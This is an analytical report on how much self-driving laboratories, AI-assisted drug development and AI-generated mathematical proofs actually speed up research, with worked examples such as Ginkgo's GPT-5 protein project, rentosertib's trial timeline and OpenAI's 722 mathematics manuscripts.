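Suppose a company wants its cells to make more of an antibody. It can adjust the culture's feeding, acidity, temperature and oxygen, and each combination it tries is one experiment. A self-driving laboratory would repeat the cycle described earlier until the yield is high enough. The cycle is a closed loop because each result is used to choose the next combination.

Most such laboratories use Bayesian optimisation to choose each experiment. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks conditions where the model predicts good results or its predictions are uncertain.

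Turning the choice into machine instructions can take a lot of work. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* describes six levels of laboratory autonomy. At level 1, a scientist still has to program the protocol and debug it once it is on the robots. AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), translates a scientist's goal into the robot's language, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). R&D World adds that it checks for errors before the instructions reach the hardware, and that its developers want to extend it beyond the single workstation it was built for. AutoLabs can shorten the setup but not the experiment itself.

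Measurement can be slow too. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an agent that takes a quick measurement first and orders a slower one only when the result is too uncertain. Within one family of alloys, a quick hardness test can often replace pulling a sample apart. The hardness test is a poor substitute when hidden pores cause the metal to break, because it can't detect them. Hur and Lee have not yet tested their agent.

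Running the loop faster only helps if the software learns from the results, and AI agents based on language models don't always do so. Hur and Lee cite an experiment in which researchers replaced the true results with shuffled ones, and the agents often kept choosing the same experiments.

### Three ways to save time

A self-driving laboratory can save time by needing fewer experiments, running more of them at once, or leaving less idle time between them. How much each helps depends on how long one experiment takes. The invented figures below compare two projects that each need twelve successive rounds of experiments. In one, a culture grows for 30 days and the team takes three days to start the next culture. In the other, a chemical reaction takes two hours and the team runs one round a day.

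| | 30-day culture | Two-hour reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 396 days | 12 days |
| Ten times as many samples per round | 396 days | 12 days |
| No idle time between rounds | 360 days | 1 day |
| Two rounds instead of twelve | 66 days | 2 days |
| Two rounds and no idle time | 60 days | 4 hours |

Twelve rounds of the culture take a year, no matter how many samples the robots can handle. Better choices that cut the twelve rounds to two save ten months of growing time, while robots that work through weekends save only five weeks. The chemists gain more from robots that never stop, which make their project twelve times as fast, than from better choices, which make it six times as fast. A speed-up measured on two-hour reactions therefore doesn't carry over to month-long cultures, let alone to experiments on animals or patients.

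Extra samples can still help indirectly. A team that tests ten times as many conditions per round may learn enough to skip some later rounds.

### What a factor of six means

Adesiji and colleagues looked at how much better choices reduce the number of experiments. The measure they reviewed is the acceleration factor:

AF = n_ref / n_AL

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a given result (n_ref) divided by the number the algorithm needs (n_AL). If the algorithm finds a strong enough alloy after 20 experiments and the reference strategy after 120, the acceleration factor is six. The reported factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of six.

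The usual reference strategy is random sampling, which means picking conditions blindly. If F is the share of all possible conditions that give a worse result than the target, random sampling has an even chance of reaching the target after n experiments, where Fⁿ = 1/2. For an even chance of finding something in the best 1%, it needs 69 experiments. An algorithm that speeds up the search by a factor of six would need about 12.

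Few chemists choose their experiments at random, so comparing the algorithms with people matters more than comparing them with random search. Of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, only two involve a person, and both are 1.3. One comes from a search for the best temperature for a synthesis, in which experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. The other compares a person with random search, so it doesn't test an algorithm.

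Adesiji and colleagues also describe a contest that gives a better idea of the speedup. Fifty expert chemists and an optimisation program each tried to maximise the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable features, using data from completed experiments. In the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the fifteenth, the program was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. This suggests that software has a larger advantage when there are many features to adjust than when there are few. The acceleration factors show the same pattern.

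The size of a factor also depends on how researchers measured it. Only seven of the 33 factors come from physical experiments run for the comparison. The median of those seven is 18, but none of them used a person as the reference. Two of the seven come from the same search for a tough structure. The factor is 18 if the target is the reference strategy's best result, and 56 if it is the algorithm's best result. The factor of 100 comes from a simulation in which 100 chosen experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones.

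None of these factors measures time, and converting them into time can reverse the result. Random sampling doesn't need feedback, so a laboratory with enough robots can run all 69 random experiments at once. If each experiment takes a 30-day culture, the laboratory would have its answer in 30 days. An algorithm that runs 12 experiments one after another would use about a sixth of the material but need 360 days. Software can avoid most of this delay by choosing experiments in batches, but it then has fewer results to guide each choice.

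Choosing experiments well also matters less when a laboratory can run many of them. In the studies Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, the algorithms' lead over random sampling was largest after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable condition and then shrank, because random sampling eventually covers the possibilities too. A laboratory that needs one-sixth as many experiments and runs them ten times as fast will therefore not always be 60 times as fast.

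### Choosing what to test in yeast

A system's choice of hypothesis is harder to score than its choice of temperature. The Chalmers yeast system, a descendant of the robot scientists Adam and Eve, makes both kinds of choice. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes how the system searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology for logical patterns. These patterns and measurements of the cells' chemistry led to 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The team picked hypotheses about five of the amino acids, a language model helped design the experiments, and robots did most of the work.

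Several predictions failed. Arginine, for example, did not protect yeast from lithium. Glutamate did not protect it from formic acid in the way the system had predicted, but the researchers fed the measurements back in, and the software suggested aminoadipate instead. In the next experiment, yeast under formic acid stress grew about 7% better for each added millimole per litre of aminoadipate. The system also keeps every result in a database. When it proposed that another amino acid, proline, protects against formic acid, earlier measurements in the database contradicted the idea, so the system gave that experiment a lower priority.

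This is a good example of a closed-loop system learning from a failure and avoiding a wasted run. The time saved is unknown, because nobody knows when a yeast biologist would have tried aminoadipate. People set the system's scope, moved plates between workstations and restocked supplies.

### Making powders through the night

The A-Lab gets much of its speed from working around the clock. Its robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes what to try next. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, its developers described a 17-day run in which it worked on 58 target materials, more than three a day. They reported that it had made dozens of new materials.

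According to Sisson, outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed about two years after the paper. The robots made the powders in a 17-day run, but people took far longer to work out what the powders were and whether anyone had made them before. The A-Lab's hundredfold speed refers to experimental cycles, not to confirmed new materials.

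People also keep the laboratory running, including students who fix its robots remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could press its start button. Researchers still set the direction of the work and decide what to test next.

### Thirty-six thousand recipes for one protein

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. Its evidence is the protein project with Ginkgo Bioworks mentioned earlier, which used an extract of broken-open cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives enough detail to show where the savings in time and cost came from.

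OpenAI's GPT-5 designed plates that each held four copies of 78 recipes. Software rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. Ginkgo's robots mixed and incubated the rest, and the results went back to GPT-5. In six months the system completed six rounds and tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for a recipe from a Stanford laboratory.

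The reactions took up little of the six months. A plate normally incubated for 20 hours, and GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse the data and design new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. At that rate, six rounds would take a little over five days. The machines probably couldn't process all 146 plates of the opening round at once, so the true minimum is longer, but most of the six months clearly went to other work. Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol for the robots, prepared and loaded the chemicals, bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the cell extract. The last three rounds took only two months, so the process got faster with practice.

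It is also unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The cell extract and the DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the Stanford recipe. Ginkgo's protocol used less of both and kept the amounts the same in every recipe, so GPT-5 did not adjust them. On the published figures, extract and DNA account for $242 of the $276 saved per gram. About half of that $242 comes from the smaller fixed amounts and half from a higher yield of protein. GPT-5's recipes helped to raise the yield, but the better extract and new DNA template that Ginkgo introduced halfway through may have helped too. From the fourth round on, GPT-5 could also read the Stanford paper.

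*Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* offers the closest comparison with conventional methods. It describes a search through more than 1,200 formulations, and Ginkgo's system tested about 30 times as many to improve on the result. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a good recipe is harder to improve than a poor one, and the Stanford group was trying to cut the cost of ingredients other than the extract and DNA. Still, the autonomous laboratory's advantage here came from running more experiments rather than needing fewer.

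Smith and colleagues believe they couldn't have worked at this scale and speed without the autonomous laboratory. That is plausible for 36,000 recipes, but a skilled team might have reached $422 with fewer, and the project had no such team to compare with. People also did the final tests by hand, in small tubes where the reactions probably got more oxygen than in the robots' plates. When the team tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard test.

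### Keeping the machines busy

AutoDNA, the laboratory in Shanghai, shows how much time better scheduling can save. Its AI agents plan experiments, search the literature, track chemicals, write code for the instruments and schedule jobs. In the longest demonstration, a user asked it to store a 46-byte quotation in DNA. The system designed, made and read 78 short strands, and recovered the text without errors. This took 162.9 hours and 9,365 machine steps on 25 instruments, and people only had to refill the reagents. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) gives 11,382 operations for the version that appeared in *Nature* in November 2026.

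AutoDNA also improved its own method for making DNA. After a handful of changes, the share of strands that gained the correct next letter in each cycle rose from 93% to about 98%, close to the rate human experts had published. The agents chose what to change, including the washing solution and the amount of enzyme, and people did not give them a list of options.

Wu and colleagues measured the gain from scheduling in two tests. When AutoDNA merged several versions of the same synthesis, the total time fell from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7, a 3.6x speed-up. When three users requested different experiments, the total fell from 472.7 minutes to 303.9, a speed-up of about 1.6x. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports a figure of 3.2x from the *Nature* paper.

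Both of Wu and colleagues' tests use the same laboratory doing one job after another as the slower baseline. A competent technician wouldn't work like that, because a pipette with several tips can fill a row of tubes in one movement. The tests did not measure the gain over a good technician, which would be smaller. The gain is also mostly in throughput. Three users finish sooner as a group because the instruments are idle less, but no reaction runs faster.

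### Renting the robots

R&D World's *The self-driving lab* calls total automation expensive, complex and out of reach for most laboratories. Banerjee, Tanjore and colleagues think self-driving laboratories in biology are worth the investment only for some problems. But a cloud laboratory spreads the cost over many customers. Ginkgo opened one to researchers everywhere in March 2026, with prices starting at $39 a run.

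If owning a robot costs $200,000 a year, including repairs and staff, renting one at $39 a run is cheaper for anyone who needs fewer than about 5,100 runs a year. Even at $200 a run, renting is cheaper below 1,000 runs a year. A cloud laboratory can therefore give a small group access to automation years before the group could buy its own robot, and the resulting speed-up may be large.

But prices stay low only if the machines are busy, and customers of busy machines have to wait. In the simplest model of a queue, jobs of varying length arrive at random at a single machine, and

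average wait = u / (1 − u) × average job length

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. A two-hour job waits two hours on average if the machine is busy half the time, eight hours if it is busy 80% of the time, and 18 hours at 90%. A project with twelve successive rounds would lose one day to waiting at 50% and nine days at 90%. Waiting matters little for a month-long culture, but it can cancel much of the gain for fast experiments, which otherwise benefit most from robots.

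Queues can also change the conditions of an experiment. When Ginkgo's cloud laboratory was busy, some plates in the OpenAI project incubated for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Others spent six hours in a different incubator, with shaking. A customer comparing recipes across such plates may attribute differences caused by incubation to the recipes, unless the laboratory reports the actual conditions, as Ginkgo did from the fourth round on.

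Customers of a cloud laboratory can order only experiments that its machines and supplies support. GPT-5's designs had to fit a fixed plate layout and set volume ranges, and most of the enzymes it proposed were not commercially available. These limits also helped keep fundamental design errors to two of 480 plates. But a researcher who wants to try an unusual instrument or improvise a step still needs a conventional laboratory.

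Faults are harder to fix from a distance. In the first round of the protein project, results from copies of the same recipe often varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 flagged the problem in its notes. Ginkgo's staff then tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some and replaced others, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Without people at the bench, the loop would have continued with poor data. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise greatly increased the number of experiments an algorithm needed to reach its best performance, especially on difficult problems.

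Depending on one cloud laboratory is also risky. If it closes or drops a service, its customers have to rewrite their protocols for other machines and check that the results still agree. Common standards for instruments would make switching easier.

### From faster experiments to faster projects

Nobody has compared one of these laboratories with a competent conventional one from the same question to a confirmed answer. So far, nobody has shown that such a laboratory speeds up a whole project, and the few estimates for whole projects are much lower than the figures for single stages. Hebenstreit and colleagues' review includes two, one for a cloud laboratory and one for a protein-engineering project. They suggest a speed-up of at most about 2x, and neither comes from a controlled comparison.

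A controlled comparison would not be especially difficult. Two teams could start from the Stanford recipe with the same budget and try to reach $422 a gram, one using robots and GPT-5 and the other using ordinary equipment and the best statistical software. An outside laboratory would confirm the results, and the measured time would include programming the robots. Researchers rarely run such comparisons because they have to pay for two sets of experiments.

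The contest might still underestimate the robots' speed if it stopped after one project, because much of the slow early work, such as writing protocols and finding faulty solutions, doesn't need repeating. Ginkgo's last three rounds took half as long as its first three, and AutoDNA reused its saved method for making DNA when it stored the quotation. A laboratory that gained no speed on its first project could be several times faster on its fifth if the fifth needed similar experiments.

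## Waiting times, clinical trials and whether simulation can replace them

Robots can't make cells grow faster, and most of the time needed to develop a drug is spent in clinical trials, after the laboratory work. To speed up medicine tenfold, AI would have to shorten those waits too. Some of them come from biology, some from statistics, and the rest from rules and organisation, which people could change.

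### Why each stage takes so long

The trial sizes and lengths below come from UNC's *Summary of the clinical trial phases*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review time comes from Antidote's *From research studies to your pharmacy shelves*.

| Stage | Typical time | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | Days to weeks | Cells have to divide, often only about once a day |
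| Animal safety studies | Weeks before the first human dose, six months to two years for long-term studies | Some harm appears only after long exposure |
| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Several months | Doctors raise the dose in steps and watch for side effects |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Patients need time to respond |
| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Researchers need enough outcomes to compare, and some side effects are rare or late |
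| Regulatory review | 6 to 10 months | Officials check the data |

Waiting times set by biology are the hardest to shorten. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, or about 20 days at one doubling a day. If a drug damages the liver only after a year of use, the damage won't appear in a six-month trial, however many people take part.

Enrolling more patients can shorten the wait for enough data. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs 300 heart attacks for a reliable comparison, and 2% of the patients have one each year. With 5,000 patients the trial takes three years, and with 15,000 it takes one. Detecting rare side effects also requires large trials. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients. In a phase 1 trial of 100 people, the chance is about 10%. This is why the Merck Manual describes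 phase 3 as a search for good and bad effects that the earlier phases may have missed.

Rules cause some delay directly, through the time officials take to review an application. AI might help them finish in days, but that would save less than a year. Most other rules make developers wait for evidence that takes time to appear, so dropping those rules would let developers go ahead sooner but without the evidence.

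These stages don't account for all the time. The longest durations in the table add up to a little over seven years, but BIO (2021), the American biotechnology trade association, puts the average time from phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years. Much of the difference probably goes to raising money, planning the next trial and finding hospitals and patients.

People can remove much of this time in an emergency, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines. According to FDAnews (2021), the vaccines took seven months on average from the first trial to emergency authorisation. Vaccines approved in the previous five years had taken a median of nine years and four months, 16 times as long. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, companies overlapped the trial phases, and infections were so common that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. An emergency authorisation requires less evidence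 than full approval, and few diseases produce cases that quickly. Still, the gain came mostly from money and organisation, and little of it came from AI.

### Faster discovery and better odds

Suppose discovery takes four years, trials and review take six, and one drug in ten that enters trials wins approval.

| Change | Years for one drug | Speed-up for that drug | Approvals per 100 drugs tested |
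|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1x | 10 |
| Instant discovery | 6 | 1.7x | 10 |
| Trials twice as fast | 7 | 1.4x | 10 |
| Success rate of 20% | 10 | 1x | 20 |
| All three | 3 | 3.3x | 20 |

Instant discovery would make the path of a single drug only 1.7 times as fast. Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% wouldn't shorten that path, but it would double the number of new drugs from the same trials. If we measure research speed by approved drugs per year, it would double, though only after a delay, because the better-chosen drugs would still spend six years in trials.

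Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the chance that a drug entering phase 1 wins approval at 6.7%, down from 7.9% three years earlier. If developers could tell in advance which drugs would succeed, and had enough good candidates to fill their trials, approvals would rise 15-fold even if trials ran no faster. Better predictions could therefore matter much more for medicine as a whole than faster discovery.

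### Rentosertib's nine-year path

Rentosertib is one of the best-documented drugs that AI helped create. It was developed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of untreated patients within two to three years. The company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a protein to block, called TNIK, and another to design molecules that block it. Chemists then made and tested the molecules, and the team had to improve the early versions because the body would have broken them down too quickly.

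*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the work from target to candidate drug took about 18 months. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) estimates three to four years for traditional methods. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* puts the time from the start of the project to the first tests in people at 30 months.

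In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6). Existing drugs only slow the decline in lung capacity, so a gain would be important. But the difference between the two groups, roughly calculated from these intervals, is 119 ml, give or take about 130, so chance could explain it. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* also reports that the quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive.

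A larger trial is now testing the result. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in phase 3, which treats patients for 52 weeks. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial will include 320 patients at 47 sites and should run until the end of 2029. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

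Phase 2a began in June 2023, so the two trials and the gap between them will take six and a half years. The 30 months before the first human tests bring the total to at least nine years. Instant discovery would have made the whole path at most 1.4 times as fast.

Yet treatment accounts for only 64 weeks of those six and a half years. The company needed nine months to enrol its 71 phase 2a patients, and 25 months passed between the last patient's final visit and the first phase 3 dose. A year of treatment has to take a year, but more hospitals, earlier funding and better tools for finding patients could shorten these delays, though a rare disease has few patients to recruit.

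### How AI-designed drugs do in trials

Early results suggest that AI-designed molecules do well in phase 1. HealthManagement's *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* reports that 21 of 24 had succeeded by December 2023. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that about 70% of all drugs pass this phase. If AI made no difference, 21 or more of 24 would succeed about 4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Companies may also have started with safer kinds of drugs.

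Phase 2 matters more because it shows whether a drug seems to work. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 40% of AI-discovered molecules passed, about the same as other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports 45% for biotech companies built around AI, compared with 29% for the industry. The two AI figures, both based on few drugs, are close, so whether AI has an advantage depends largely on which industry average one uses.

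If AI-developed drugs do better in phase 1 but no better in phase 2, their overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to about 8.4%. If the more favourable phase 2 figures also held and phase 3 stayed the same, it would reach about 13%, which would roughly double the number of new drugs. But Ren Feng, Insilico's chief scientific officer, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, because too few have finished late-stage trials.

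Some AI-discovered drugs have not got past early trials, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

The drug closest to approval is Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib. Takeda has submitted phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 patients and expects an FDA decision in the first quarter of 2027. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that, in a separate trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the share for a rival drug. AI's share of the credit is disputable, because the company that discovered zasocitinib combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. According to the AIAIAI.FYI tracker, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug as of October 2026.

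Zasocitinib also shows why a drug that works quickly can still need long trials. About 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin by week 16, but people with psoriasis may take such a pill for decades, so Takeda followed patients to week 52 and ran another study of long-term safety.

### Predicting how a cell will respond

A simulation removes a wait only if researchers trust it enough to skip the experiment, as they often can with AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure. A less accurate simulation can still help them choose which experiments to run, but they have to wait for those experiments to finish.

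Biologists would like to simulate whole cells. In a typical experiment, they switch off one gene (a "perturbation") and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. A model trained on many of these experiments could predict the effect of switching off a gene that researchers have never tested. If its predictions were reliable, a search for drug targets that now takes ten rounds in the laboratory might need only one, to confirm the answer.

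So far the predictions are not very good. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared deep-learning models with a simple linear model. The linear model gives each gene a list of numbers and predicts the cell's response as a weighted sum of them. On perturbations left out of the training data, the linear model matched or beat the deep models, including large ones pretrained on data from many cells.

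Some scores make the models look better than they are. Suppose switching off a gene changes the activity of 100 genes out of 10,000. A model that always predicts no change is right about 99% of the genes but is useless to a biologist. *The Delta Gap* (2026) therefore scores only the predicted changes. On one large dataset, a trivial linear model beat every version of the deep models tested.

*The Delta Gap* also tests a method that predicts the response to a perturbation by copying the responses to the most similar known ones. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the real changes, where 1 would be perfect. When the method used the real results to find the most similar perturbations, the correlation rose to 0.59, which would still explain only about a third of the variation.

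Other tests favour deep learning. *STRAND* (2026) reports that a deep model scored 7.1 to 7.2 on a measure of how well predictions distinguish one perturbation from another, while a linear model scored 5.0, the score expected by chance. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that its model beat earlier methods in every setting tested. *AmbiModBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, cites both the 2025 study and a rebuttal whose title claims that deep models do outperform "uninformative baselines" on well-calibrated measures. Such baselines are easier to beat than a linear model fitted to the data.

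The choice of score and task clearly affects which model ranks first, and model developers have an incentive to report the tests their own model does best on. None of these results looks strong enough to let a biologist skip the experiment. Drug developers also need to work backwards, from the change they want in a cell to a gene that would cause it. In a benchmark described in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, models built to predict effects did little better than chance at finding causes in cell types that were not in their training data.

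Better cell models would mainly help early in drug development. A perfect simulation of cells in a dish could replace months of laboratory work, but it would not show how a drug affects a person, who has many organs and may have other illnesses or take other medicines.

### Simulated patients

Some companies are trying to simulate clinical trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up that gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials before the results were known. The forecasts were right for five of the six trials whose results have since come out. This is a fairer test than predicting old results, which a model may have seen in training, but someone tossing a coin for each trial would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time.

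Even an imperfect forecast could be useful for screening drugs before trials. Suppose a company has 100 candidate drugs, of which ten would succeed. A simulation rejects 58 of the 90 failures, but also two of the ten successes, and the company never learns that those two would have worked. Of the 40 drugs left, eight would succeed, so the success rate has doubled to 20%. If the company has enough candidates, it could fill the freed trial places with other drugs that pass the simulation and get twice as many approvals.

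Skipping the trial would require far more accuracy, because four in five of the remaining drugs would still fail. City News Service quotes Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models in chemistry, as saying that good models exist for atoms and proteins but not for people. Even so, he would not be surprised if phase 3 results became predictable within five years. Predictions will probably be least reliable for drugs that work in a new way, because there are no earlier trials of similar drugs to learn from. A century of medical progress in a decade would need many such drugs.

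### Shorter trials and the objection from safety

Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate endpoint, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about and stands in for it, as tumour size can for survival. The rentosertib trial measures lung capacity because waiting for enough deaths would take longer or need more patients. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and can require a later trial to confirm that benefit.

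A drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. Novartis's pelacarsen lowers the blood level of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol. In September 2026 the company said that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial, the result that BioinvestGPT got wrong. If lowering the blood level had been enough for approval, patients might have taken pelacarsen for years without that benefit.

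AI may find better surrogates. In the rentosertib trial, for instance, patients with larger drops in the blood level of one scar-related protein tended to gain more lung capacity. But researchers first have to check any substitute for a slow experiment against the experiment itself, so a new surrogate mainly speeds up later trials.

Adaptive trials also save time by letting researchers check the data at points agreed in advance, when they can drop a weak dose, stop the trial or go straight into the next phase. A design that combined phases 2 and 3 might have removed part of rentosertib's 25-month gap. But if researchers check five times and accept any result that would arise by chance 5% of the time, a useless drug passes about 14% of the time, so they have to set a stricter threshold at each check. Stopping early because a drug seems to work also leaves less time for late side effects to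 appear.

Regulators are also relying less on animals. A US law passed in 2022 ended the requirement to test drugs on animals before trials in people, and in 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace many animal tests of antibody drugs with human cells and computer models. This may save less time than it seems to, because developers usually run the longest animal studies alongside human trials. Dropping those studies saves money and animals but often doesn't bring approval sooner. Only the shorter tests done before the first human dose delay the whole project.

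KSL reports that US health regulators announced new initiatives to speed up trials around the start of October 2026, and that a federal official said these could open a path for predictive AI in clinical development. So far, the FDA has accepted more modest uses of AI. According to Singh, the first AI tool it qualified for use in drug trials, in December 2025, helps pathologists score liver biopsies.

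Shortening a trial leaves more for doctors to learn after approval. UF Biotility's *Drug development overview* notes that safety information is never complete when a drug is approved, and that a drug's true safety becomes clear only over months and years of use. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. If 300 people take it in a trial, there is only a 26% chance that even one of them will be harmed. If a million people then take the drug, it will harm about 1,000 of them. Many patients with a fatal lung disease would accept that risk to get an effective drug several years sooner. The same risk would be much harder to justify for psoriasis, which rarely kills and already has effective treatments.

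## What happens in fields that need no laboratory

Mathematicians, programmers and AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond. If research is slow mainly because of physical work, AI should be suddenly speeding up these fields. It has nearly done so in mathematics, where AI models now produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. Programmers write far more code than before but release only somewhat more software. AI research still depends on equipment because its experiments run on scarce computer chips.

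### 722 manuscripts in a day

Mathematicians took up AI quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026) reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. Some of that rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit using AI, but 6% of the August preprints credited it with a substantial part of the research.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls them a broad range of new results. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, which may each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and a typical result took as much computing as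 three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about one problem in eleven. If the failures took as long as the successes, 500 copies of the model could have attempted every problem in a day.

Checking the results takes much longer. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results also have a proof in Lean, a language for the formal verification described earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November. If each family has one main result, people would still have to check about 215 of them. At one week each, that would take one specialist four years. Many specialists can share the work, but each result needs someone who knows its topic.

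Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated both the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

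A correct proof can still be hard to use. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones did, and Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era.

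It is also unclear how much of the work people did. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying that such claims remain unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of its own problems, because the questions were so specialised that nobody at OpenAI seemed likely to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to choose research questions too, at least in mathematics.

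### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

A collection of successes can't show how often a model fails, so Epoch AI built a test from the open problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, picked 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A human solution to any of them would deserve publication in a high-level journal. The AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so no referee needs to judge the answer.

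Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models, allowing each model one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access, only a stored library of older papers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, solved two of 68 conjectures (3%). A full run costs at most $20,400, so each of Astra's solutions cost at most about $10,200, including the failed attempts. That is cheap compared with the months a mathematician might spend on one such problem.

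All 68 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) were open in August 2026. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to the test's results page. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom estimates that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Even if people solved a few of the 17 without AI, this is the clearest sudden rise in research output in the fields considered so far.

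OpenAI worked outside Epoch's rules, so the rise from two to 17 does not measure how much better the new model is than Astra. Engadget notes that OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the computing time for individual problems. It may have spent far more than $300 on some problems. Three-quarters of the conjectures also remained open. The test includes only questions that somebody has already stated precisely, whereas mathematicians also spend time working out which questions to ask and which definitions to use.

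### After the proof

OpenAI's most famous proof shows what can go wrong even after a computer has checked it. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it.

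Mathematicians spent the next four weeks trying to follow the accompanying paper. Then a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the computer had checked one proof while people were reading the other.

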